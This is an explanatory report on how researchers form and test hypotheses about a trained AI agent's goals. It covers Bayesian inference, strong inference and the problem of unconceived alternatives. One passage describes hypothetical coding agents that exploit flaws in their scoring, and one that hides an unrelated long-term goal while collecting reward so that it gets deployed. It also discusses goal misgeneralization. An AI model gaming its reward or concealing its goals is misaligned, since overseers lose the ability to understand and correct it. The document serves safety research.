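# Where hypotheses about an AI agent's goals come from, and the problem of unconceived alternatives

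## What it means to attribute a goal to a trained agent

To attribute a goal to a trained agent is to explain and predict its actions by naming an outcome they tend to bring about. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) do this because a system can learn a goal other than the one its developers intended, and the difference may stay hidden until the system meets a situation that was not in its training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems". Investigators usually propose a few candidate goals and check each one against the system's behavior. This check can favor only a goal that someone has proposed, so the source of the candidates limits what the investigation can find.

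### Agents, rewards and training

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, which change what it observes next. Examples include a chess program and a robot that looks for trash in an office. A trained agent chooses its actions using a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets these weights, so nobody writes the rule for choosing actions by hand. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a scoring program gives the result a number called the reward, and the training program changes the weights so that actions that led to high rewards become more probable. The training objective is the quantity, such as total reward, that training pushes the agent to increase.

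A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software then samples one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the network on a very large body of writing. Afterwards they often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that raters like or for code that passes tests. The model becomes an agent when other software carries out the actions its text specifies and returns the results as more text. For example, Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid of squares by naming one move at a time.

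During training, a scoring program outside the network produces a reward, which only determines how the network's weights change. The reward does not enter the network as an instruction, so it need not become the agent's goal, as people often suppose. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though no dog has ever received anything for it. Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the circuitry that recognizes trash and moves toward it. Turner argues that the robot will not also come to pursue the reward, at least not as its main aim. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives the general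 rule that training strengthens whichever internal computations cause high-scoring behavior. Training acts on what the network does, and many different reasons for doing it would get the same score.

As a reader pointed out in a comment on Ringer's essay, the breeding analogy wrongly suggests that training draws at random from all the networks that would score well. Training moves the weights in small steps from a starting point, and some high-scoring networks are much easier to reach than others. Turner's conclusion is also in dispute. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post asking for proofs or experiments on the matter, reports an objection from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. If Gwern is right about many of them, "obtain reward" is a good candidate goal for agents trained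 with those algorithms, but investigators still have to check it against behavior like any other candidate.

### The corridor and the blue door

In an invented case, developers want an agent that goes to a blue door. They train it in a corridor where it can step left or right. The door is always at the right end, with a lamp above it, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise. After enough training, it always steps right, wherever it starts. Investigators then list two candidates for the goal it has learned: "reach the door" and "go right".

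The developers intended the door to be the goal. Going right is a proxy, a goal that accompanied the intended one in training and that the agent could have learned instead. Pursuing either goal would have earned the full reward every time. Neither goal involves the lamp.

### A goal as a prediction

If the job were only to describe the training runs, there would be nothing to choose between the two candidates. They part company when somebody moves the door to the left end. An agent whose goal is the door turns around, and an agent whose goal is to go right walks away from the door until it meets the wall. So the useful definition of a goal is the outcome that an agent's actions tend to bring about across situations, including situations absent from its training. (Researchers have built real agents that competently pursue the wrong goal after a change of this kind, and they call the failure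 goal misgeneralization.)

The definition follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict it. It makes no claim about feelings or conscious wishes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. That description helps a biologist guess what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever goes on inside the bear.

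In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right at even odds. Getting the cheese scores +1 and missing it scores −1. For each average score a mouse could achieve, they find the most random behavior that achieves it, which gives a family of imaginary mice ranging from ones that always miss to ones that never do. The real mouse's goal-directedness is how much better the best member of this family predicts its moves than a coin toss does. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best predictor has an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 and the coin has ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that never misses has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the most that a single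 two-way choice allows. So does a mouse that always runs from the cheese, since the position of the cheese predicts its moves just as well. On the corridor agent's training runs, the same calculation gives "reach the door" and "go right" identical values.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such numbers measure only how well a formal model fits the system, not a property of the agent, and that the answer depends on how the modeler has defined goals and agents. The mouse's goal might be to eat this piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, or to stave off hunger. Likewise, "reach the door" in the corridor example might mean this door, any door or anything blue. The objection is weaker if the aim is prediction, because versions of a goal that predict the same actions everywhere don't need to be distinguished, and versions that predict different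 actions can be treated as separate candidates. But this leaves a great many candidates. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that researchers who watch behavior and researchers who look inside the network both assume that somebody can enumerate the goals, which is far from obvious.

Some researchers doubt whether words like "belief" and "desire" apply to language models at all. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat this as an empirical question and apply much the same standard as Dennett. They infer a single degree of belief from a model's answers and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the inferred degree of belief was a useful description. This result about beliefs leaves open whether the same models have stable goals.

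A candidate goal can also predict an agent's behavior very well and still be incomplete. Arghal and colleagues instructed GPT-OSS-20B to reach a target square in a grid. When they left a useless key in the grid, the model still made an optimal move about 97 percent of the time. Yet it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, which may partly account for this. Even so, "reach the target" did not fully explain where the agent went, and the researchers could not have discovered this from the 97 percent figure alone.

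### Many goals, one behavior

The ambiguity in the corridor is normal. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an agent seems to be maximizing from its behavior, have studied the problem for decades. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) notes that in one fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with what an agent does. Some are degenerate. For example, a reward that is the same for every action makes all behavior optimal. Others make the same actions optimal in this environment but different actions optimal in another. The paper shows that an experimenter who can choose new environments can resolve the second kind of ambiguity but not the first. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for agents whose choices are partly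 random, behavior in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to an added constant.

These theorems depend on strong assumptions. Arghal and colleagues write that Amin and Singh's result assumes that the agent sees everything, maximizes its reward optimally and generalizes perfectly, and that the observer can design the environments. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

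Behavior also depends on the agent's model of the world, so an observer who knows the goal may still be unable to predict the behavior. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and aims at the best average outcome. By their equations, A succeeds with 40 percent of ordinary patients and B with 60 percent, and the AI has learned these effects correctly. Suppose it then treats patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues write down two models of the disease that agree on every observation from ordinary patients. Under one, B would succeed with 80 percent of the new patients and A with 20. Under the other, A would succeed with 80 percent and B with 40. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, and so cannot predict its choice. They also derive conditions under which past behavior does rule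 out particular choices in a new environment.

The differences between rival hypotheses about a widely used AI system's goals can matter a great deal. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second network that rates the work. Three kinds of agent could do equally well in training. One pursues the reward itself. Another pursues an unrelated long-term goal and collects reward because high reward leads developers to deploy it. A third has a well-tuned mix of narrower aims, such as passing the tests and pleasing the rater. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that all three would exploit flaws in the scoring when they could but would act very differently after deployment.

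### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Investigators with several candidates can attach a probability to each and revise it as evidence comes in. A candidate's prior is its probability before they take the behavior into account. Its likelihood is the probability of that behavior on the supposition that the candidate is the agent's goal. Its posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the three: multiply each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then divide by the sum of these products over the whole list, so that the posteriors add up to one. For candidates $G_1$ to $G_n$ and observed behavior $B$,

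$$P(G_i \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid G_i)\,P(G_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(B \mid G_j)\,P(G_j)}$$

Here $P(G_i)$ is the prior, $P(B \mid G_i)$ the likelihood and $P(G_i \mid B)$ the posterior.

To get a likelihood, investigators need a model of how an agent with a given goal would act. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which applies the rule to the goals of animated characters, uses a common model in which actions are more probable the better they serve the goal. A constant sets how reliably the character takes the best action available. Every hypothesis starts with the same prior, and the probabilities change with each move on the screen. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) instead gives nearby goals higher priors, in inverse proportion to the effort needed to reach them.

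In the corridor, both candidates predict that the agent will walk right, so their likelihoods are equal and the ratio of their probabilities remains at its prior value. More training runs would not change that ratio, but a single run with the door at the left end could change it a lot.

### Writing the list and testing it

An investigation of this kind has two steps, listing candidate goals and testing them. Bayes' rule applies only to the testing. The sum in its denominator covers only the listed goals, so an unlisted goal receives no probability, however well it would have predicted the behavior. Work on goal recognition, which infers an agent's goal from its actions, follows the same order. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) computes posteriors over a set of hypothetical goals that must be specified before the calculation begins.

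Some methods replace the list of candidate goals with a formula that covers a range of them, so nobody has to write out each one. MacDermott and colleagues do this for cases where investigators have only a vague suspicion, for example that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. They search for the best predictor across a family of scoring functions. Somebody still has to choose the family, and the method cannot find a goal outside it, just as a list-based method cannot find a goal missing from the list.

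It is easy to write a useful list of goals an animal might have. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the "four Fs" (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) as reasonable guesses in most situations. There is no such standard list for language models, and researchers dispute whether the models have drives at all. This report examines how investigators come up with lists of possible goals for language models, and what those lists leave out.

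Investigators can find candidate goals in several ways. They can start from the training objective and ask what else would have earned the reward, which in the corridor might give "set off whatever detects an arrival at the door". They can list everything that accompanied the intended goal in training, such as the lamp. They can borrow human drives, such as curiosity, or goals from theories of AI risk, such as gaining power or staying in operation. A computer can generate candidates from a grammar by combining verbs such as "reach" and "avoid" with every object in the corridor. Investigators can also watch the agent in many odd settings, without a hypothesis in mind, until it does something unexpected, or search inside the network for activity that tracks the door, the lamp or something nobody had considered. Nearly all of these methods might miss a goal built on a concept that humans lack.

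## Testing rival goals against each other, and what the test cannot reach

Scientists in other fields have long tested rival hypotheses against each other, as investigators do with candidate goals, and have argued about how well the method works. The two papers they cite most often came from a geologist in 1890 and a biophysicist in 1964.

### Several hypotheses at once

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), Chamberlin argued that scientists with only one explanation grow fond of it, noticing the facts that suit it and neglecting the others. A hasty guess then becomes what he called a ruling theory. Treating the guess as a working hypothesis, used to suggest what to look at next, helps somewhat, but people get attached to working hypotheses too. His remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation together, so that the investigator, like a parent of several children, has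 no favorite. He also thought that each hypothesis would suggest observations that the others wouldn't, which makes it harder to overlook something.

Chamberlin believed several rival hypotheses could each be partly right. Geologists of his day disagreed about whether rivers, glaciers or a sagging crust had made the basins of the Great Lakes. He thought all three had, perhaps with other causes, and that the task was to estimate how much each had contributed. An agent's goals could be mixed in the same way. The language model that Arghal and colleagues sent through a grid headed for its target and also went out of its way for a useless key, so a test that picks one goal and discards the other would misdescribe it. Elliott and Brook (2007), in *Revisiting Chamberlin*, complain that later scientists have often forgotten or misrepresented the core of his message.

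### Platt's steps

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, combined Chamberlin's family of hypotheses with an older idea of Francis Bacon's, that science advances by ruling things out. Strong inference consists of three steps and a loop:

1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise a crucial experiment, one whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of the hypotheses, as nearly as possible.
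3. Carry out the experiment so that it gives a clean result.

The scientist then repeats the procedure from step 1, splitting the surviving hypotheses into finer ones. Platt compares this to climbing a tree, where the result of each experiment determines which branch to take.

In one of his examples, chemists wanted to know whether the bonds around a benzene ring alternate between two kinds or are all equivalent. If they alternate, there should be five different compounds with two of the ring's hydrogen atoms replaced. If they are equivalent, there should be three. Chemists counted three, which settled the question.

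Platt's main reason for insisting on exclusion comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Evidence that clearly disagrees with a hypothesis can rule it out, but evidence that agrees never proves it, because somebody may later think of another hypothesis that fits as well or better. A scientist who rules out a hypothesis at every step therefore wastes the fewest steps. His second reason is social: if each scientist has one theory, an exclusion is a defeat for somebody, but nobody minds losing one of several hypotheses that belong to no one. He also claimed that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing much faster than other fields because their scientists habitually worked this way.

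In the corridor, step 1 gave the hypotheses "reach the door" and "go right", and the crucial experiment of step 2 is to move the door to the left end. In step 3, the investigators run enough trials, from enough starting points, to be sure which way the agent tends to walk. If it walks left, they rule out "go right" and split the remaining hypothesis into "reach a door of any color" and "reach anything blue", which they could test by putting a red door at one end and a blue box at the other. The biologist Douglas Fudge, who gives Platt's paper to every new member of his laboratory, adds a step between listing the hypotheses and designing the experiment, in which students write down what each hypothesis predicts. He often has to remind them that this is different from what they expect to happen. It is easy to make the same mistake with an agent, because people tend to expect it to do the sensible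 thing.

### Objections to strong inference

O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, make eight criticisms, several of them about history. They argue that Platt never demonstrated that the faster sciences use the method more than the slower ones, that more faithful accounts of some of his own examples do not show scientists using it, and that other important advances came from different methods. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* argues that Platt wrote an inspirational tract more than a formal method, and that his critics and followers both took it far too seriously. Fudge's defense rests on his own experience that hard problems yielded when he spent time each day on this kind of analysis. That is one scientist's testimony, so whether strong inference speeds up science remains unproven, but the historical criticisms do not undermine the logic of excluding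 hypotheses.

Another of the eight criticisms does. According to the Quine-Duhem thesis, named after the philosophers W. V. Quine and Pierre Duhem, an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, but only together with auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie with the hypothesis or with any of the assumptions. Suppose the door is at the left end and the agent walks right. The investigators can exclude "reach the door" only if they assume that the agent can recognize a door at the left end. A network that has only seen the door against the right-hand wall may have learned to recognize it only there, so an agent looking for the door might still walk right. The investigators can test this assumption separately, for example by starting the agent next to the door, but that test will rest on assumptions of its own.

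O'Donohue and Buchanan also say that nobody can write a complete list of alternative hypotheses. Accepting a hypothesis because its listed rivals have all failed is called eliminative inference, and it is reliable only if the list includes the true hypothesis. Fudge accepts this condition. He writes that strong inference works only if the answer is one of a handful of reasonable explanations, and he quotes Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth. Platt was also optimistic that the possibilities could be listed. He recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard said at a 1958 conference that there were only about five ways, not fifty, in which cells could possibly make proteins.

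Szilard could say so because chemistry already limited what molecules might do. In 1906, Duhem had doubted that physics offers such guarantees. If two theorems of geometry contradict each other, one must be true, but two rival hypotheses in physics may both be false. His example was light, which might be neither particles nor waves. Hypotheses about what a neural network has learned seem closer to Duhem's case than to Szilard's, because training can reinforce a response to anything in the input that correlated with reward. Platt offers little help here, since he says that step 1 requires invention and refers readers elsewhere for how to do it.

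### Twenty trials in the corridor

Real agents make mistakes, so one trial seldom rules out a goal. Bayes' rule instead shifts the probabilities of the candidate goals gradually, and a worked example shows what happens when the list of candidates is incomplete.

Suppose the corridor agent learned neither listed goal. It walks to the lamp, which nobody suspected. The investigators run 20 test trials and in each one place the door and the lamp at the left or right end at random, independently of each other. They assume that an agent with either listed goal would act on it 90 percent of the time and do the opposite 10 percent of the time. The agent goes to the lamp in all 20 trials, with these results:

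| Position of the door | Agent went left | Agent went right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left (10 trials) | 6 | 4 |
| Right (10 trials) | 5 | 5 |

It went to the door's side 6 + 5 = 11 times and to the right 4 + 5 = 9 times. The likelihoods of the 20 choices, $B$, are

$$P(B \mid \text{door}) = 0.9^{11} \times 0.1^{9} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-10}$$

$$P(B \mid \text{right}) = 0.9^{9} \times 0.1^{11} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-12}$$

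The first likelihood is $(0.9/0.1)^2 = 9^2 = 81$ times the second. With equal priors, "reach the door" has a posterior probability of 81/82, or about 98.8 percent, although reaching the door is not the agent's goal.

An agent that wanted the door and made 10 percent errors would have gone to the door's side about 18 times out of 20, so both candidates fit the data very badly. The posterior doesn't reflect this, because Bayes' rule divides by the sum over the list, which leaves only the candidates' performance relative to each other. Investigators can check how well each candidate fits in absolute terms, but that is a separate calculation. The 98.8 percent also depends on the assumed error rate, an auxiliary assumption like the one about the agent's eyesight. With 30 percent errors, the ratio falls to 5.4 and the posterior to 84 percent. With 1 percent errors, the ratio is 9,801 and the posterior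 is 99.99 percent.

### A prior of zero

The investigators did not list "go to the lamp", so its prior was zero, and therefore

$$P(\text{lamp} \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid \text{lamp}) \times 0}{P(B)} = 0$$

whatever the likelihood is. The posterior after one trial is the prior for the next, so further trials can't help either. Yet the lamp explains the 20 choices far better than anything on the list. With the same 10 percent error rate, its likelihood is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, which is $9^9$, or about 387 million, times that of "reach the door".

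If the investigators had given the lamp a prior of one in a million and split the rest equally between the two other goals, the lamp's posterior after the 20 trials would be 99.9 percent. Evidence can easily overcome a very small prior but not a prior of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore recommended what he called Cromwell's rule, which reserves priors of zero and one for logical falsehoods and logical truths. The investigators broke this rule without noticing. The lamp got a prior of zero because nobody mentioned it, not because anyone judged it impossible.

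### When every listed goal is false

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, when none of the listed hypotheses is true, the posterior probability collects in the long run on a particular subset of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe this subset as the listed hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over observations drawn from the truth, of the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis, and it is zero when the hypothesis matches the truth perfectly.

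So the posterior concentrates on the candidate that diverges least from the truth, and the design of the test can determine which one that is. Suppose the investigators had been careless and put the lamp on the door's side in 70 percent of trials. "Reach the door" would then match the agent's choices 70 percent of the time, and its divergence would be −(0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1) = 0.76 per trial. "Go right" would match half the time and have a divergence of 1.20. In a typical run of 20 trials, the agent would go to the door's side 14 times and right 10 times. The likelihood ratio would be $9^4$, or 6,561, in favor of the door, and more trials would make the investigators more confident in this wrong answer.

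With random placement, both candidates match the agent half the time and both have a divergence of 1.20. Berk's theorem allows for such ties, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles among the tied hypotheses. The corridor shows why the probabilities usually don't stay near 50 percent each, even though nothing in the agent's behavior favors either candidate.

Only the 10 trials with the door at the left distinguish the candidates, since both predict a move to the right in the others. In those 10 trials, each move to the left multiplies the ratio by 9 in favor of the door, and each move to the right divides it by 9. The agent follows the lamp, which is placed at random, so it is equally likely to go left or right in each trial. Moves in the two directions balance on average, but the gap between them in any one experiment tends to grow roughly with the square root of the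 number of trials. A gap of two is enough to make the investigators 98.8 percent sure of one candidate. If the lamp had stood at the other end in two of the six trials where the agent went left, they would have been that sure of "go right".

A tie after 10 such tosses happens about 25 percent of the time. In the other 75 percent of cases, one false goal gets a posterior probability of at least 98.8 percent. After 1,000 tosses the chance of a tie is 2.5 percent, so longer experiments make false confidence more common.

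*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) analyzes this behavior in general and illustrates it with a fair coin. It compares two equally wrong hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 40 percent of the time and that it lands heads 60 percent of the time. After 1,000 tosses, only about 27 percent of datasets leave both hypotheses with a probability between 1 and 99 percent. After a million tosses, fewer than 1 percent do. In the limit, each hypothesis gets a probability of 1 in half of datasets. When the hypotheses are 42 and 60 percent, the first is less wrong, so its probability must eventually approach 1. Yet after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still gets a probability above 99 percent in 14.8 percent of datasets. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem arises when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. If they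 are 40 and 42 percent, the posterior correctly favors 42.

Yang and Zhu tried to explain why Bayesian programs in evolutionary biology often give a probability near 100 percent to family trees that conflict with one another. They suggest that equally wrong models may be a major cause. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same overconfidence in applications in economics and neuroscience, and notes that a moderate change in the data can move nearly all the probability from one model to another. A reader's comment on a 2024 blog post of the same name proposes a remedy called bagging, which averages the posteriors from many resampled versions of the data. In the corridor, bagging would lower the 98.8 percent, but the lamp would still have a probability of zero.

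### Adding "none of the above"

An obvious reply is that the investigators should have added a third entry, "some other goal". Barnard made the case for such an entry in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015), a reprint of remarks from a 1962 volume. Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and he thought we can never list all the hypotheses that might explain the data. The catch-all hypothesis is that none of the listed hypotheses is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's medical example, a doctor considers several known diseases and adds "some unknown disease". When researchers discover a new disease, it becomes a separate hypothesis, and the catch-all then covers only the diseases still unknown.

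Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for each entry, and for the catch-all there isn't an obvious one. Titelbaum (2024), in a textbook on Bayesian reasoning, takes Einstein's general theory of relativity as his example. If the theory is false, it is not clear what anyone should expect an experiment to show, because that depends on what is true instead. The same goes for the corridor. Let the catch-all have a prior of $\tau$ and let $x$ be the probability it gives to the 20 observed choices. Then

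$$P(\text{door} \mid B) = \frac{\frac{1-\tau}{2}\,P(B \mid \text{door})}{\frac{1-\tau}{2}\left[P(B \mid \text{door}) + P(B \mid \text{right})\right] + \tau x}$$

With $\tau$ set at 10 percent, the answer depends almost entirely on what the investigators imagine "some other goal" to be:

| What "some other goal" would make the agent do | $x$ | Posterior of "reach the door" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid the lamp, with 10 percent errors | $10^{-20}$ | 98.8 percent |
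| Choose at random | about $10^{-6}$ | 0.15 percent |
| Go to the lamp, with 10 percent errors | 0.12 | about 1 in 86 million |

Setting $x$ by assuming that the agent moves at random would have revealed a problem here, but that setting isn't neutral, because "the agent moves at random" is a specific hypothesis and not the same as "none of the above". If an unlisted object stood on the door's side in 17 of the 20 trials and the agent always went to it, "reach the door" would look 175 times more probable than random movement, and the problem would go unnoticed.

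Titelbaum notes that the likelihood of a hypothesis's being false is well defined in some special cases, when the alternatives form a finite list that covers everything. The corridor is such a case only if the agent pays attention to nothing but the door and the lamp. The door and the lamp each have two states, so there are four situations, and such an agent, if it always acts the same way in the same situation, can follow one of only 16 rules. The investigators could list all 16, but the list would omit an agent that walks toward a crack in the floor.

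Some philosophers have responded by not assigning numbers to the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, trace the idea to Abner Shimony, who suggested in 1970 that the catch-all have no numerical prior. They add that its likelihood should be indefinite too, since it has no content beyond "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses". In their "vocal" version, $\tau$ and $x$ stay in the equations as unknowns. In their "silent" version, every probability is conditional on the truth being somewhere on the list. Both versions preserve comparisons between listed hypotheses, because the unknowns cancel in the ratio. The investigators can still say that "reach the door" is 81 times more probable than "go right", but not that it is probable.

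John Earman, another philosopher of science, said that when somebody thinks of a new theory, its probability comes from "shaving off" part of the catch-all's. He was not satisfied with this, partly because each later theory would have to get its probability from a smaller remainder. Wenmackers and Romeijn believe they avoid the problem because they never say how large the remainder is.

Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant kitchen. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1 percent of its dishes with salmonella and a careless one 20 percent. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this is $10^{-10}$ for the careful kitchen and $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for the careless one, so the results favor the careless kitchen by a factor of more than three million. But the inspector begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated.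 Wenmackers and Romeijn let her take this hypothesis out of the catch-all, give it a prior after seeing the results, and count the same five results in its favor. Investigators who thought of the lamp could do the same with the notes on their 20 trials, and the lamp hypothesis would immediately become more probable than the door hypothesis.

Five positives out of five were very improbable on both of the inspector's hypotheses, which gave her a clue that both might be wrong. Eleven out of 20 would be a similar clue in the corridor, if anyone checked. Wenmackers and Romeijn deliberately leave the decision to introduce a new hypothesis outside their model, and someone still has to think of the right one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from the history of science that even excellent scientists have repeatedly failed to do this.

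## Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argued against scientific realism, the view that the central claims of our best theories are probably at least roughly true. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists often accept a fundamental theory by eliminative inference.
2. Eliminative inference is reliable only if they can be reasonably sure that they have considered all the plausible alternatives.
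3. Past scientists in nearly every field could think of only one or a few theories that fit their evidence well. Their successors kept finding radically different theories that fit the same evidence just as well.
4. Present scientists are no better at thinking of every serious possibility.
5. So our best theories about remote parts of nature probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of, and we should use these theories without believing them.

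The second step would hold even if scientists had never missed anything. Suppose a laboratory's list of candidates includes an agent's true goal in 70 percent of its investigations, and its tests identify the true goal 99 percent of the time when it is on the list. The laboratory then finds the true goal in about 69 percent of its investigations (0.70 × 0.99). Perfect tests would raise this only to 70 percent.

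Stanford sets aside far-fetched rivals, such as Descartes's demon who feeds us false experiences, because they cast doubt on all knowledge equally. He argues that the rivals in his historical examples were serious, since later scientists accepted them. He limits his conclusion to subjects where we have good reason to doubt that we can list every plausible possibility. He thinks these include nearly all fundamental theorizing about things far removed from our senses. Elimination can still work in other subjects. Fudge quoted Sherlock Holmes's rule about eliminating the impossible, and Holmes once used elimination to infer that a murderer had forced a man to take poison. Novick and Scholl point out in *Presume It Not* that Holmes was choosing among causes that people already knew about, and that he himself cited earlier poisonings in Odessa and Montpellier.

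### What Darwin did not think of

Stanford's detailed examples are three nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868, Charles Darwin proposed pangenesis, the hypothesis that every cell in the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules. These circulate, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive cells, which carry them to the offspring, where they direct growth. As Novick and Scholl explain, the hypothesis accounted for many observations. Children would resemble their parents, and could inherit traits their parents had acquired during life, because they grew from their parents' gemmules. Gemmules drawn to the site of an amputation could regrow a limb, and gemmules that had lain dormant for generations could make a child resemble a distant ancestor.

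Darwin assumed that the parent's features cause the child's, with gemmules carrying the influence from one body to the next. He did not consider that both might be effects of a common cause, as in modern genetics, where a mother and daughter have similar noses because both noses grew under the influence of genes and the mother passed on copies of hers. He did not recognize this kind of theory as a serious rival even when his cousin Francis Galton presented one. Darwin wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that if pangenesis were stillborn, he felt sure it would reappear some day under another name.

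Ruhmkorff (2011) recounts in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Galton and August Weismann missed possibilities too. Galton did not consider that a hereditary unit's effect might depend on which other units are present, or that hereditary material might direct the making of organs without turning into them. Weismann did not think of a process that would leave a complete copy of the organism's hereditary information in a specialized cell, such as a skin cell.

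Stanford stresses that these scientists had never thought of the later theories, rather than considering and wrongly dismissing them. In effect, each theory had a prior of zero, like the lamp in the corridor.

### Two neighboring arguments

Stanford's argument needs only rivals that fit the evidence we have now, provided that each time scientists decide what to believe, there is probably another such rival they haven't conceived of. Many philosophers have worried instead that every theory has empirically equivalent rivals, which make the same predictions about everything we could observe. For example, Newton's physics predicts the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford concludes that nobody has shown such rivals to be common. Some ways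 of constructing them only repeat Descartes's idea that a demon might be deceiving us. Others add an untestable claim to a theory, such as a velocity for the whole universe, which scientists can drop while keeping the theory.

Only this weaker kind of rivalry matters for goals, because investigators don't need to distinguish between goals that predict the same actions in every situation.

Stanford's argument also differs from the pessimistic induction, which philosophers associate with Larry Laudan. That argument is that many successful past theories turned out to be false, so today's successful theories are probably false too. A realist can reply that today's theories are much more successful than the old ones. Stanford's induction is instead about the people who devise theories. Sterpetti considers this shift crucial in *On Mizrahi's Argument against Stanford's Instrumentalism* (2018),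 citing Patrick Forber, Juha Saatsi and others. Theories may have changed in character, but we have no evidence that people have become better at imagining every alternative.

### Is the induction new?

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists usually fail to think of the theories their successors will adopt. He agrees that Stanford's argument is new but calls it "something of a novel red herring", because realists can answer it equally well with their existing reply to the pessimistic induction, which is that false theories have true parts that later theories keep. J. J. Thomson, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all believed in its negative charge. Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory, although physicists later dropped the ether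 that Fresnel believed in.

Stanford answers that realists who give up so much of their theories have won a pyrrhic victory, and that they can identify the lasting parts only in hindsight, so the reply gives no guidance about current theories. Chakravartty responds that scientists can identify these parts in advance by testing whether they know a property's causes and effects well enough to manipulate things with it systematically. Physicists could do this with charge, but Darwin, Galton and Weismann could not do it with their hereditary particles, so a careful realist would not have been especially committed to their theories.

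Sterpetti and other philosophers use P. D. Magnus's three-line summary of Stanford's argument. In 2010, Magnus defended the argument's importance. He argued that the pessimistic induction is based on the failure of past theories, whereas Stanford's argument helps explain why they failed. He thought the argument supports doubt about some theories but not about most of science.

### Individuals and communities

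Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 2008 that Stanford's evidence mostly concerns three men who worked within a span of about 25 years, when few people studied heredity. According to Ruhmkorff, they argue that the scientific community fairly quickly came up with the alternatives each man had missed, and that today's much larger community can search more thoroughly.

The abstract of Stanford's 2006 paper, *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, attributes the failure to past "scientific communities" as well as individual scientists. In the book, Stanford adds that the range of serious alternatives seems to have no definite boundary, so no finite search would exhaust it. In a 2015 article, he argued that professional careers, peer review and large projects have made research more conservative, which leaves modern communities more exposed to the problem than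 earlier ones.

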